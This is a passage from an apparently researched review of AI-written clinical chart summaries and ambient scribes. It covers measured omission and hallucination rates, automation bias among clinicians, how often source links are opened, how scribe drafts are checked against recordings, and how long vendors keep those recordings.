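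That is reassuring for this use, but these doctors were treating the patients they read about and could compare the draft with what they remembered. A surgeon meeting a patient for the first time can't do that. If the draft left out something the doctor had also forgotten, the 25% would not include that omission.

In an older study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarized 100 visits to the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Each summary was based on a single doctor's note of about 800 words. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the whole note and found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%.

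Inaccuracies fell from 36% of summaries with GPT-3.5 to 10% with GPT-4, and hallucinations from 64% to 42%, but omissions only fell from 50% to 47%. Both models date from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to current software. Most omissions had little potential for harm, but an emergency physician scored two as potentially causing permanent harm: one summary didn't mention that staff had called a stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

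Epic's summarizer produced a similar pattern in a 2024 test at UC San Diego. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors five times. The version tested also ran on GPT-4.

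Reviewers find many more omissions when software points to candidates. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays. Their program then picked ten sentences from each patient's notes that seemed important and were missing from the summary. Two clinicians judged every candidate separately. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. Both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 cases.

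The Stanford pilot used the same model to write its drafts, though with more steps, and its doctors noted omissions in only a quarter of them. The higher figure has weaknesses too. The clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study had never met the patients, and they saw a short AI-written explanation beside each candidate, which may have swayed them. The list also contained no decoys, so it's unclear how often they would have confirmed a sentence that didn't matter.

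### Doctors leave things out too

None of these rates shows that a summary is worse than what a doctor would have written. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at a hospital in Seoul in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency physicians each wrote discharge notes for the same 50 cases, first from scratch and then by editing drafts from the hospital's own model, Y-KNOT-EDN. An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions. Of the 36 notes the physicians had written from scratch for those cases, 21 (58%) left out the same item as the draft.

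Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items were unimportant. They may be right, but the other 15 notes did include the item. The doctors took a median of only 69.5 seconds per handwritten note, and people working at that speed can all skip something that matters. It is safer to conclude that the drafts left out much the same things as hurried doctors do. Three other physicians, who didn't know which notes were which, rated the drafts slightly more complete than the doctors' own notes (4.34 against 4.03 out of 5). After the doctors edited the drafts, their completeness score fell to 4.23.

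Studies differ on whether AI summaries leave out more than doctors' summaries do. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital without knowing who had written which. The median completeness score was 4.5 for the AI and 5 for the physicians, but the total scores were equal because the AI's summaries were more concise. A comparison of 100 inpatient stays at UCSF also found more omissions in the AI's summaries but no difference in overall quality, according to Healthcare Innovation. In Shemtob and colleagues' British study, the AI was better than the doctors at including important information.

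These results show that the doctor's note can't be treated as a complete list for grading the AI, but they don't settle whether doctors or the AI omit more.

### Missing for whom?

An unsupported claim is wrong for every reader, but whether something counts as an omission depends on what the reader wants to know. The woman's eye pressure would be clutter in a summary for her knee surgeon but the main point in one for her eye doctor. In Kahl and colleagues' test, a physician complained that a summary prepared for a colonoscopy listed allergic rhinitis, bunions and chicken pox. The tool used one fixed prompt for everyone, which Kahl and colleagues suspect caused some of the omissions, because emergency and primary care physicians look for different things.

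Even clinicians with the same task disagree. Of the 141 candidates that at least one of Lin and colleagues' reviewers confirmed, both confirmed only 71. *CARE* describes software that flags likely omissions. When its developers tested it on summaries of 15 consultations, it failed to flag 6.7% of the real omissions by one clinician's judgment of what mattered and 21.0% by the other's.

The published rates therefore depend heavily on who decided what was missing, and how:

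| Study | What counted as an omission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | An item that auditors found missing from the draft | 6 in 50 drafts |
| Stanford pilot, per TechTarget | Whatever the treating doctor noted in feedback | 25% of drafts |
| Williams and colleagues | Anything in the note that the reviewers considered relevant | 47% of summaries |
| Lin and colleagues | A sentence proposed by software and confirmed by both clinicians | 96% of summaries |

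One way around the disagreement is to test a summary by using it. *DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025) feeds summaries into a program that makes a clinical prediction, to measure how much of the information needed for that prediction they keep. The method doesn't require a list of important facts, but it measures only what matters for that one prediction. A summary could pass a test about heart failure without mentioning the cefazolin allergy.

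### Left out, or never read

A summary can lack a fact because the model was given it but left it out, or because the model never received the note containing it. Physicians in Kahl and colleagues' study encountered both problems. One pointed out that a summary didn't mention a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes did. Another complained that a length limit had restricted the summary to two notes. Comments about such technical limits came up 27 times. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including the summary itself.

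In the UCSF emergency study, the model had the entire note, so every omission was something it had been given but left out. A better prompt or a second look at the same text might have recovered those facts, but neither can recover facts from a note the software never opened.

The difference also affects what a clinician might find by accident. If the model read a note but left out a fact, a link from another statement may still open that note. A surgeon checking the metformin claim could scroll down and notice the allergy, though this is less likely if the link shows only the supporting sentence. If the software never opened the letter, no link will lead her to it.

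Retrieval can exclude much of a chart. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomized trial of Epic's outpatient summarizer with 284 physicians. According to the registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, the tool picks recent notes automatically unless the doctor chooses others, and it stops at 24,000 characters or 30 notes. The character limit is about 4,000 words, or 7% of the median Wisconsin emergency patient's chart in 2022. Epic's inpatient tool used 5.8% of the available notes (see the previous section).

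The developers of Y-KNOT-EDN deliberately gave it only parts of the record that were reliable and consistently filled in, and left out those likely to cause hallucinations. This probably makes the drafts more accurate, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it may also limit the software in very complex cases, where a stray document is most likely to matter.

### Ways to find what is missing

Hospitals can give the software a checklist, as Verma and colleagues did for heart failure. A list for patients about to have surgery would include allergies and blood thinners, so the model would have to look for both. An empty line on a checklist is also easier to notice than a sentence missing from a summary. But specialists have to write a list for each purpose and keep it up to date, and each list covers only what they thought of.

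A checklist can also turn an omission into a false denial like the one at NYU Langone. If the software hasn't read the letter about apixaban, it might fill in "Blood thinners: none". A safer entry would be "No blood thinner mentioned in the 30 notes searched; letters from other hospitals not searched".

#### A second pass

Hospitals can also run software that compares the summary with the notes and looks for gaps, but asking an LLM judge whether anything important is missing works badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with something added or altered. They then counted how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, where guessing would give 50%. Eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the copy had added or altered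 content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

Fox and colleagues think the judge fails because an omission gives it no text to examine. They have the model first list the facts in the source, then check for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version, which does everything in a single request, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Even that version missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Fox works at Composo, an evaluation company with a commercial interest in improved judges, though these results are not very favorable to the new method. The source in these tests was one conversation, and a chart holds far more facts to list.

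Lin and colleagues labeled each sentence in the notes from 5,000 past hospital stays according to whether the doctor's own summary reflected it. They trained a small model on these labels to predict which sentences a doctor would include, so they don't rely on a language model to decide what matters. For a new patient, the small model ranks all the sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI's summary covers the top 100. Any sentences it doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

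The program that Lin and colleagues built to find omissions takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. It judges importance with a model trained on doctors' choices. When a language model did this instead, clinicians confirmed fewer of the candidate omissions (3.3 per summary instead of 5.6). But the trained model will also learn doctors' habits, including whatever they routinely forget to write down. Its top 100 sentences contained only about half of those that the labels marked as worth including. Lin and colleagues didn't measure what share of all omissions the program finds, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each patient.

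*CARE* tries to guarantee that share. A hospital sets a limit, such as leaving no more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average, and the software adjusts its thresholds on past examples until it meets the limit. In two sets of hospital records, the software had to flag 62% and 66% of all sentences, so a clinician who reviewed every flagged sentence would have read most of the record. On long documents, the software usually still missed at least one omission.

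The developers' small study also tested the flags, in 75 reviews by three clinicians. Without flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in an average of 11.4 minutes, although they were looking for gaps. With flags, the share marked by either the clinician or the software rose to 79.0%, and the time stayed the same. That figure includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance in so small a study. The reference list of omissions also came from a language model.

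#### Showing the notes and asking questions

The easiest remedy is to show which notes the software used. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes summaries with references to the notes where details were discussed, which partly does this. A surgeon who sees that every reference is to a clinic note from the past year can guess that the software hasn't read much else. A list of what it didn't read would be more direct, but for a patient with 359 notes it could have more than 300 entries. The entries could be grouped, as in "Not read: 212 notes from before 2024, 14 scanned documents, 3 letters from other hospitals." The surgeon might then open the three letters. The list wouldn't show whether they contain anything important, or which facts the model read but left out.

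When readers can question the chart, the person who knows what the summary is for decides what is relevant. The surgeon can ask Scout or ChatEHR whether the woman has ever reacted badly to an antibiotic. If the software finds the letter, the surgeon can check the answer against it, but a "no" is reliable only if the search was thorough. At Scout's median wait of about 40 seconds, five questions take 3 minutes 20 seconds, almost exactly as long as the New York clinicians spent on their whole chart review, though the surgeon can do other things while the software works.

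The surgeon also has to think of what to ask. Before any operation she will ask about allergies and blood thinners, with or without software. She is less likely to ask whether the patient's last anesthetic went badly if it was given at a hospital she doesn't know the patient visited.

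## Do clinicians open the links?

Nobody appears to have published how often clinicians open the source links in chart summaries. Duke could probably produce a count, because Scout's log stores every task with its response and citations. Yeh and colleagues use that log to report who used Scout, what they asked for, how long the answers took and what they cost, but they don't report in their main text how many evidence cards users opened. Parambath and colleagues let their 46 participants inspect as many or as few statements as they liked, but didn't publish a count of clicks.

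A count of opened links would also be easy to misread. Suppose a surgeon gets a Scout answer with 37 claims, the average in Duke's hand check, and opens one link. That is about 3% of the links, but a hospital that counts summaries with at least one opened link would record 100%. She may also check claims without clicking, by asking the patient whether she takes a blood thinner or by looking up the hemoglobin in the results tab.

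### Web searches and chatbots

The best click data come from ordinary web users. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, generated answers that appear above the search results and cite a few websites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, analyzed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an Overview, and users clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of query and each person's habits, but because the data are observational, something else could still explain it.

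The 1% is probably a little low. Chapekis and colleagues recorded only each user's next action, so they missed anyone who tried an ordinary result first and the cited source afterwards. They also matched clicks against only the first three links in each Overview, and they collected those links in April, after the browsing had taken place. Correcting for these limitations might double or triple the figure, but clicks on cited sources would still be rare.

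The 1% figure is a poor guide to hospitals. Many searches have no stakes, and the searcher has no duty to check anything. A cited link in a search also opens a whole website, whereas a Scout citation opens the relevant note with the passage marked. But the tendency to read less of the sources behind a fluent answer may carry over, as some clinicians at NYU Langone said they sometimes skipped full notes.

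A small study of chatbots comes closer, because its participants had to judge whether the answers were accurate. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots and studied each answer, with no instructions about the references. They clicked on ChatGPT's references at a rate of about 12% and hovered over them to see a preview at a rate of about 22%. They did both less often with the other eight chatbots. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots whose references Ouyang and Narechania had scored as less accurate.

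The main text doesn't specify whether the 12% is a share of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so the students opened about one reference per answer in the first case, and a reference in about one answer out of eight in the second. The questions were also on topics such as why leaves change color in the fall, where a student can judge an answer fairly well without a source, whereas a surgeon can't use general knowledge to check whether an unfamiliar patient's hemoglobin is 13.1.

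The students hovered over links more often than they clicked them. If a hospital adds the hover previews that Verma and colleagues' physicians asked for but logs only clicks, it will miss most of the checking. But a mouse can also cross a link by accident, so counting hovers overstates how much checking happens.

### What clinicians report about their own checking

For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most of these regular users relied on ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, the regular users reported checking 70.3% of the outputs line by line before entering them in the record, with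 a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points.

Thirty-six of the 56 users had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. They reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for the others. Stoiacovici and colleagues think that finding an error makes people more careful, but it is just as plausible that people who check more find more errors.

Users who trusted the tools more reported checking less, with a rank correlation of −0.31 (95% confidence interval, −0.53 to −0.06). The square of that correlation is about 0.10, so the rankings for trust and checking share only about a tenth of their variance. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether trust reduces checking or whether people who rarely check see few mistakes and so come to trust the tool.

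None of this concerns source links. A consumer chatbot doesn't link its text to the hospital's chart, and "line by line" might mean comparing each line with the record or only reading the draft for anything odd, which would not catch a plausible wrong dose. The respondents were also reporting how well they perform a professional duty, and more than half of the invited staff didn't return the questionnaire, so 70% is more likely to be an upper bound than a central estimate. Nearly half the clinicians surveyed about Epic's inpatient tool were comfortable with little verification.

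### The discharge drafts at New York University

A better test is to see which errors remain after a clinician's review. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 at NYU Langone Health, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had two accounts of the hospital stay, one by the patient's clinicians and one by a tool inside Epic that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents, who were not told which was which, had 10 minutes to look through the patient's chart and 3 minutes to edit each account.

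The residents changed less of the AI's text (31.5% of characters, compared with 44.8% of the clinicians'). Eight attending physicians then spent 10 minutes with each chart and compared the two edited versions, again without knowing the source. They rated the AI-drafted versions as clearly more complete. On freedom from confabulations, the study's word for hallucinated or otherwise erroneous statements, the 200 comparisons came out like this:

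| Attending's verdict on confabulations | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |
| Version that began with the clinicians' text had fewer | 52 (26.0%), 43 of them only "slightly" better |
| Version that began with the AI's text had fewer | 19 (9.5%) |

The attendings compared versions and did not count errors, so the study can't show how many mistakes got through. Two attendings rated each pair, and Small and colleagues treated the two ratings as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

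Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors, and they list automation bias as one possible cause. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. But the AI's drafts probably contained more errors before editing, which could also explain the result. The models could not read a whole admission at once, so the tool wrote summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. If an AI draft starts with four errors and a clinician's draft with two, and residents remove half the errors from each, the AI draft still ends up with more errors, although the residents were equally careful with both. To demonstrate automation bias, the researchers would have needed to count the errors before and after editing and find that residents removed a smaller share from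 the AI's drafts.

The residents also had very little time. An average AI draft had 282 words, which takes more than a minute to read at 250 words a minute, so they had less than two minutes to compare it with what they remembered of the chart and correct it. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out that the residents didn't know the patients, which may have limited their ability to notice subtle errors. The study is therefore a poor model of discharge, when the person editing has usually looked after the patient, and a better model of the surgeon who reads a summary about a woman she has never met.

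NYU Langone responded by linking every fact in a generated summary to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Small told the outlet that users should know that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". Neither the paper nor the article includes a measure of whether the links helped. The hospital's planned randomized trial would turn the tool on for some clinicians and not for others, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they take. This would test the whole tool, links included, against no tool. Comparing error rates before and after the links were added wouldn't isolate their effect either, because newer models can read far more at once and no longer need summaries of summaries.

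### Wrong advice in front of a radiologist

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the most quoted measurement of automation bias in medicine, a mammography experiment. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

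| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labeled images right. The drop is large partly because it compares bad advice with good advice, which itself improves accuracy. Without advice, radiologists might have scored below 80%. Sánchez adds that the study used no real AI, that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and that the readings didn't affect any patient.

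These radiologists could see the mammogram on the screen next to the suggestion, without opening a link, and many still went along with the suggestion. So a clinician who opens a source link might also accept a wrong claim, especially if the passage takes some judgment to interpret. Most chart claims are easier to check than a mammogram, however. A surgeon who opens the link behind "Hemoglobin 13.1" and sees 10.1 can spot the error without interpreting anything. The mammography result applies more closely to claims such as "her heart failure is stable", where the passage leaves room for interpretation.

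The ten correct suggestions at the start also resemble people's early experience with a new tool. A clinician who opens every link in her first week and finds no errors has good reason to open fewer in her second, and will be poorly prepared for the first error.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. On the scans with these false findings, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI but only 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both times. This conflicts with the mammography result, but with only 30 readings per group, it is weak evidence that expertise can protect people completely.

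Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share they found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Readers seem to have assumed that there was nothing to see in unmarked areas. A surgeon could similarly assume that a patient isn't taking apixaban if a summary doesn't mention it.

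Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In another trial in the review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six written cases. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In a further experiment, physicians did about equally badly when the same wrong advice was attributed to a human expert, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice.

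### Three reasons to leave a link closed

A log of opened links doesn't show why a surgeon closed a summary without opening the link behind the hemoglobin value. She may be trusting the tool without good reason, she may have chosen to spend her time on the claims that could change the operation, or she may already know the value because she saw the result last week.

Parambath and colleagues' participants described the second behavior when they praised being able to check only important or unexpected statements. Checking what is important and checking what is unexpected miss different errors. A surgeon who checks only unexpected statements won't open the source for a hemoglobin of 13.1, because that value is normal. A surgeon who checks whatever matters for the planned operation will open it, but she may skip an invented gallbladder operation that would matter to a later doctor with a different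 question.

Prior knowledge protects a surgeon against errors about the distant past but makes her more vulnerable to errors about the last three weeks. If she saw the woman in June, she remembers that the woman took no blood thinner. If the summary wrongly repeats this, it matches her memory, and she has even less reason to check. At a first appointment, she knows only what is in the referral letter, so prior knowledge mostly can't explain an unopened link, which leaves trust or selection.

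### What a study would have to record

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to put known errors into summaries and record which ones clinicians catch. The errors have to differ in how much they matter and in whether the clinician could already know the truth. Here is what each explanation predicts for a surgeon who met the knee patient some months ago:

| Planted error | If she trusts the summary too much | If she checks the claims that matter | If she relies on knowing the patient |
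|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's hemoglobin given as 13.1, not 10.1 | Misses it | Catches it by opening the link | Misses it, because it is new |
| A stroke that the patient never had | Misses it | Catches it by opening the link | Catches it without opening the link |
| Childhood eczema that the patient never had | Misses it | Misses it, at little cost | May catch it without opening the link |

Real surgeons will mix these behaviors, so the patterns would show up as differences in how often they catch each kind of error. A low click rate mostly reflects sensible choices about which links to open if clinicians catch most of the important errors and few of the trivial ones, but not if they miss both kinds equally often.

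The study would also need a group that reads the same summaries without links, since otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether links help anyone catch errors. Some summaries should contain no planted errors, to measure how often clinicians "correct" true statements. Errors should be fairly rare, because readers who find one in every summary will start looking for them. The researchers should record time, opened links and hovers along with the errors caught, to see which checks led to which corrections.

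*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counts an answer as automation bias when it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Applied to charts, this scoring rule would distinguish a surgeon who copies the AI's incorrect 13.1 into her plan from one who misreads the laboratory table and writes 11.0. It would still attribute some errors to automation bias that people would have made unaided, which is another reason to include a group that works from the chart alone.

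The size of such a study is manageable. Suppose clinicians catch 50% of planted errors without links and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 70%. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), the number of errors needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.

That makes 180 planted errors. If half the summaries contain one, clinicians would have to review 360 summaries, or 12 each for 30 clinicians. The study would need somewhat more because errors reviewed by the same person aren't independent, and more still if the researchers want to compare important errors with trivial ones.

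The clinician study in *CARE* recorded the edits that its three clinicians, all co-authors, made to the summaries, but not whether they accepted or rejected each of the software's flags. With the software's help, they removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences and left the other 44% in, even though they had the source open and were looking for faults.

Researchers can't safely plant errors in the summaries of patients under treatment. They could use the charts of past patients, but clinicians in an experiment may be more careful than on a busy ward because they know someone is watching, or less careful because they know nobody will come to harm.

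### Do unopened links raise trust?

A participant in Parambath and colleagues' study said that clicking through to the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary". Readers could easily come to trust a summary because they can click, whether or not they do. Ouyang and Narechania's students were satisfied with answers even though they had mostly left the references closed, and the researchers suspect a "trust gap". But every chatbot in that study gave references, so the students might have been just as satisfied without them. Parambath and colleagues didn't test a version without links either.

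Sánchez cites evidence that explanations added after an AI has made its prediction can raise trust without making clinicians better at telling right from wrong output, though he classes this as a signal, not an established result. A source link is better than such an explanation because the clinician can use it to check the summary against the original note. If she never opens the link, it may also raise her trust without helping her catch errors.

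If the software withholds a link when it finds no passage for a claim, a clinician would be justified in trusting linked claims somewhat more, even without opening the links. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true, and the software finds a passage for 95% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. Then 85.5 true claims and 4 false ones have links, and a linked claim is true about 95.5% of the time, up from 90%. The surgeon gains this information without clicking, provided she notices which claims have no link. If the software links every claim, as Scout is designed to do, a link gives her no reason to trust one claim more than another.

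An experiment could test how links affect trust by giving three groups the same summary with working links, no links or link markers that don't open. If the third group rates the summary as more reliable than the second group does and catches fewer planted errors, the markers alone are creating unearned trust. The result may depend on how visible the links are. Parambath and colleagues' interface shows no citation marks, which participants said kept the text easy to read.

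## How does checking differ when the source is a recorded conversation?

The surgeon who sees the woman with the bad knee may use another AI tool, an ambient scribe, which records the consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. In one respect the surgeon can check this draft more easily than a chart summary, because its source is a single conversation that she took part in. But the recording may disappear within days, and other clinicians will then rely on a note they can't check against it.

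### From audio to transcript to note

An ambient scribe first uses speech recognition to transcribe the audio and assign each phrase to a speaker. A language model then writes the note from the transcript. *For the record* (2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that this second step takes judgment because it involves deciding what is clinically relevant and what the note can safely leave out.

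Suppose the patient brings her husband, and the draft note contains four errors:

| Line in the draft | What happened in the room | What the transcript has | What playing the audio adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on a blood thinner | She said "I'm now on a blood thinner" | "I'm not on a blood thinner" | The right word |
| Takes sertraline for anxiety | Her husband said that he takes it | "I take sertraline for anxiety", labeled as her words | A man's voice |
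| No swelling of the knee | The surgeon felt swelling but didn't mention it aloud | Nothing | Nothing |
| Has diabetes | She said she takes metformin, which her doctor prescribed for prediabetes | "I take metformin" | Nothing |

The first two errors were already in the transcript when the language model wrote the note. A surgeon who opens the linked passage will find that it supports the false claim, so she can correct it only from the audio or her own memory. The model introduced the last error when it wrote the note, and she can catch that one by reading the passage, because taking metformin doesn't prove that someone has diabetes. The recording didn't capture the swelling, so only the surgeon can correct that line.

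Scribes in clinical use make similar mistakes. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) quotes an Australian warning about confusing "medication" with "mediation" and a Welsh health board's warning about swapping "does" and "does not". Doctors at the University of California, Davis, found a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's and another that wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. The commentary *Beyond human ears* (2025) describes notes that record examinations that never took place.

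A camera could capture some of what people show but don't say, though it couldn't feel the swelling. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), software that processed video of simulated medication histories got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Only 10 of those errors were omissions. In one of the other 36, the software recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

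### What the links open

Abridge, an American company that says more than 150 health systems use its scribe, links notes to the recording. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, when a clinician highlights any text in the draft, the software highlights the matching transcript passage. Double-clicking the passage plays the audio. The clinician could catch three of the four errors this way if she listened as well as read.

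Microsoft's Dragon Copilot gives physicians a coarser way to compare the note with the conversation. They can open the transcript beside the note and search it for a word, as Microsoft's *Use split view* explains, and each turn has a speaker label and a timestamp. But Microsoft's *Review the transcript* says the software labels a third person in the room "Unknown", and a Spanish transcript appears as one block of text that doesn't separate the speakers. With such a transcript, the surgeon couldn't tell from the labels whether the wife or the husband takes sertraline.

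Dragon Copilot's version for nurses fills in flowsheets, the grids where they record vital signs, pain scores and similar values. Before filing a value, a nurse can open its "ambient source", the words the software based it on. Microsoft encourages nurses to do this selectively. Its *Model and coach review of AI-generated output* tells trainers to present review as a quick step and, when something looks wrong, to "focus on key details, not a full review". That advice works for a blood pressure of 12 over 80, which is obviously wrong, but not for a wrong value that looks plausible.

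### Vendors' accuracy claims and measured error rates

Abridge claims a word error rate of 12.7% on one of its own benchmarks. This is the number of words that the software adds, drops or swaps, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. At that rate, a ten-minute conversation at 150 words a minute would have about 190 errors. Most of them probably don't matter, and *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by the company's researchers Oberst, Liang and Lipton, also reports that the software caught 97.0% of medical terms. But turning "now" into "not" adds only one word error and probably doesn't affect the score for medical terms. The recordings aren't public, so outsiders can't check these figures or the comparison in which Abridge's software beat rival products.

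The errors that matter to a clinician are those in the draft note. In a pilot at UC Davis in July and August 2024, volunteer physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own visits (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% |
| Hallucination (something nobody discussed) | 11.5% |
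| Accidental inclusion (a real remark that the software misattributed or shouldn't have included) | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |
| Any error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |

The last row represents 19 drafts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3.4% to 8.2% (95% Wilson confidence interval). At 5.3%, about 400 of the 7,545 notes the software wrote during the pilot would have contained an error of this kind before review. The figures include only errors that the physicians noticed, and a physician who had forgotten part of the conversation would not have reported its omission. The tool dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

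Other published rates look much lower because the researchers counted errors per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination. An eight-sentence note has an 11% chance, which is close to the rate at UC Davis.

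Smaller studies found similar problems. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* (2026), six of 68 notes from an orthopedic office had critical inaccuracies, and in five of those the software had put background words or fragments of conversation into key parts of the note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products, and each left something out at least once.

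Hospitals can't tell from the editing record whether anyone checked a note. In the 960 pilot notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. But physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so many of their edits were probably stylistic, and a physician may have read an untouched note closely and found it correct. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (2026), a study of a European health system, excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits because the researchers couldn't tell which ones clinicians had used as written.

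### Checking from memory

Clinicians can check the draft against their memory of the conversation, which can reveal omissions that source links can't. If the draft leaves out the patient's fall in August, the surgeon may notice because she heard about it. This may be one reason physicians at UC Davis reported omissions more often than any other error.

Memory fades, though, and a clinician who sees 16 patients in a day may confuse one with another. The UC Davis physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came after more than 21 hours. Clinicians don't remember everything even when they write the note themselves. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026), which analyzes clinicians' online accounts, includes one from a clinician who might have forgotten some details if the AI hadn't captured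 them. When the draft and the clinician's memory differ, either could be wrong, and the clinician needs the recording to find out which.

Anyone who wasn't in the room depends entirely on the recording. Oberst and colleagues explain that, without links, an auditor would have to read a long, unfamiliar transcript to judge a single sentence, so Abridge gives its own reviewers the same linking tool.

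### How long the recording lasts

Vendors' help pages give very different schedules for deleting recordings. Medscape's *How do I delete a recording in Scribe* gives 72 hours, and Athelas' *Scribe Retention Policy* lets each site choose a period as short as one day. Nextvisit AI's *How Long Is Recorded Audio Stored?* gives 30 days, but its live transcription mode saves no audio. Abridge lets each hospital choose the period. According to its *Accidental Recording in Wrong Patient Appointment*, nobody can delete a single visit early, even one recorded under the wrong patient's name.

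Microsoft keeps Dragon Copilot's audio and transcripts for up to 90 days, according to its *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*, but nurses lose access much sooner. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* says nurses can't play back the audio and can read the transcript only during the current shift, while Nuance's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* gives 48 hours. The source view disappears as soon as the nurse files the values. For most of the 90 days, the nurse who filed a value therefore can't check it against the conversation, although selected Microsoft employees may still open the recording or transcript to resolve support requests or improve the software.

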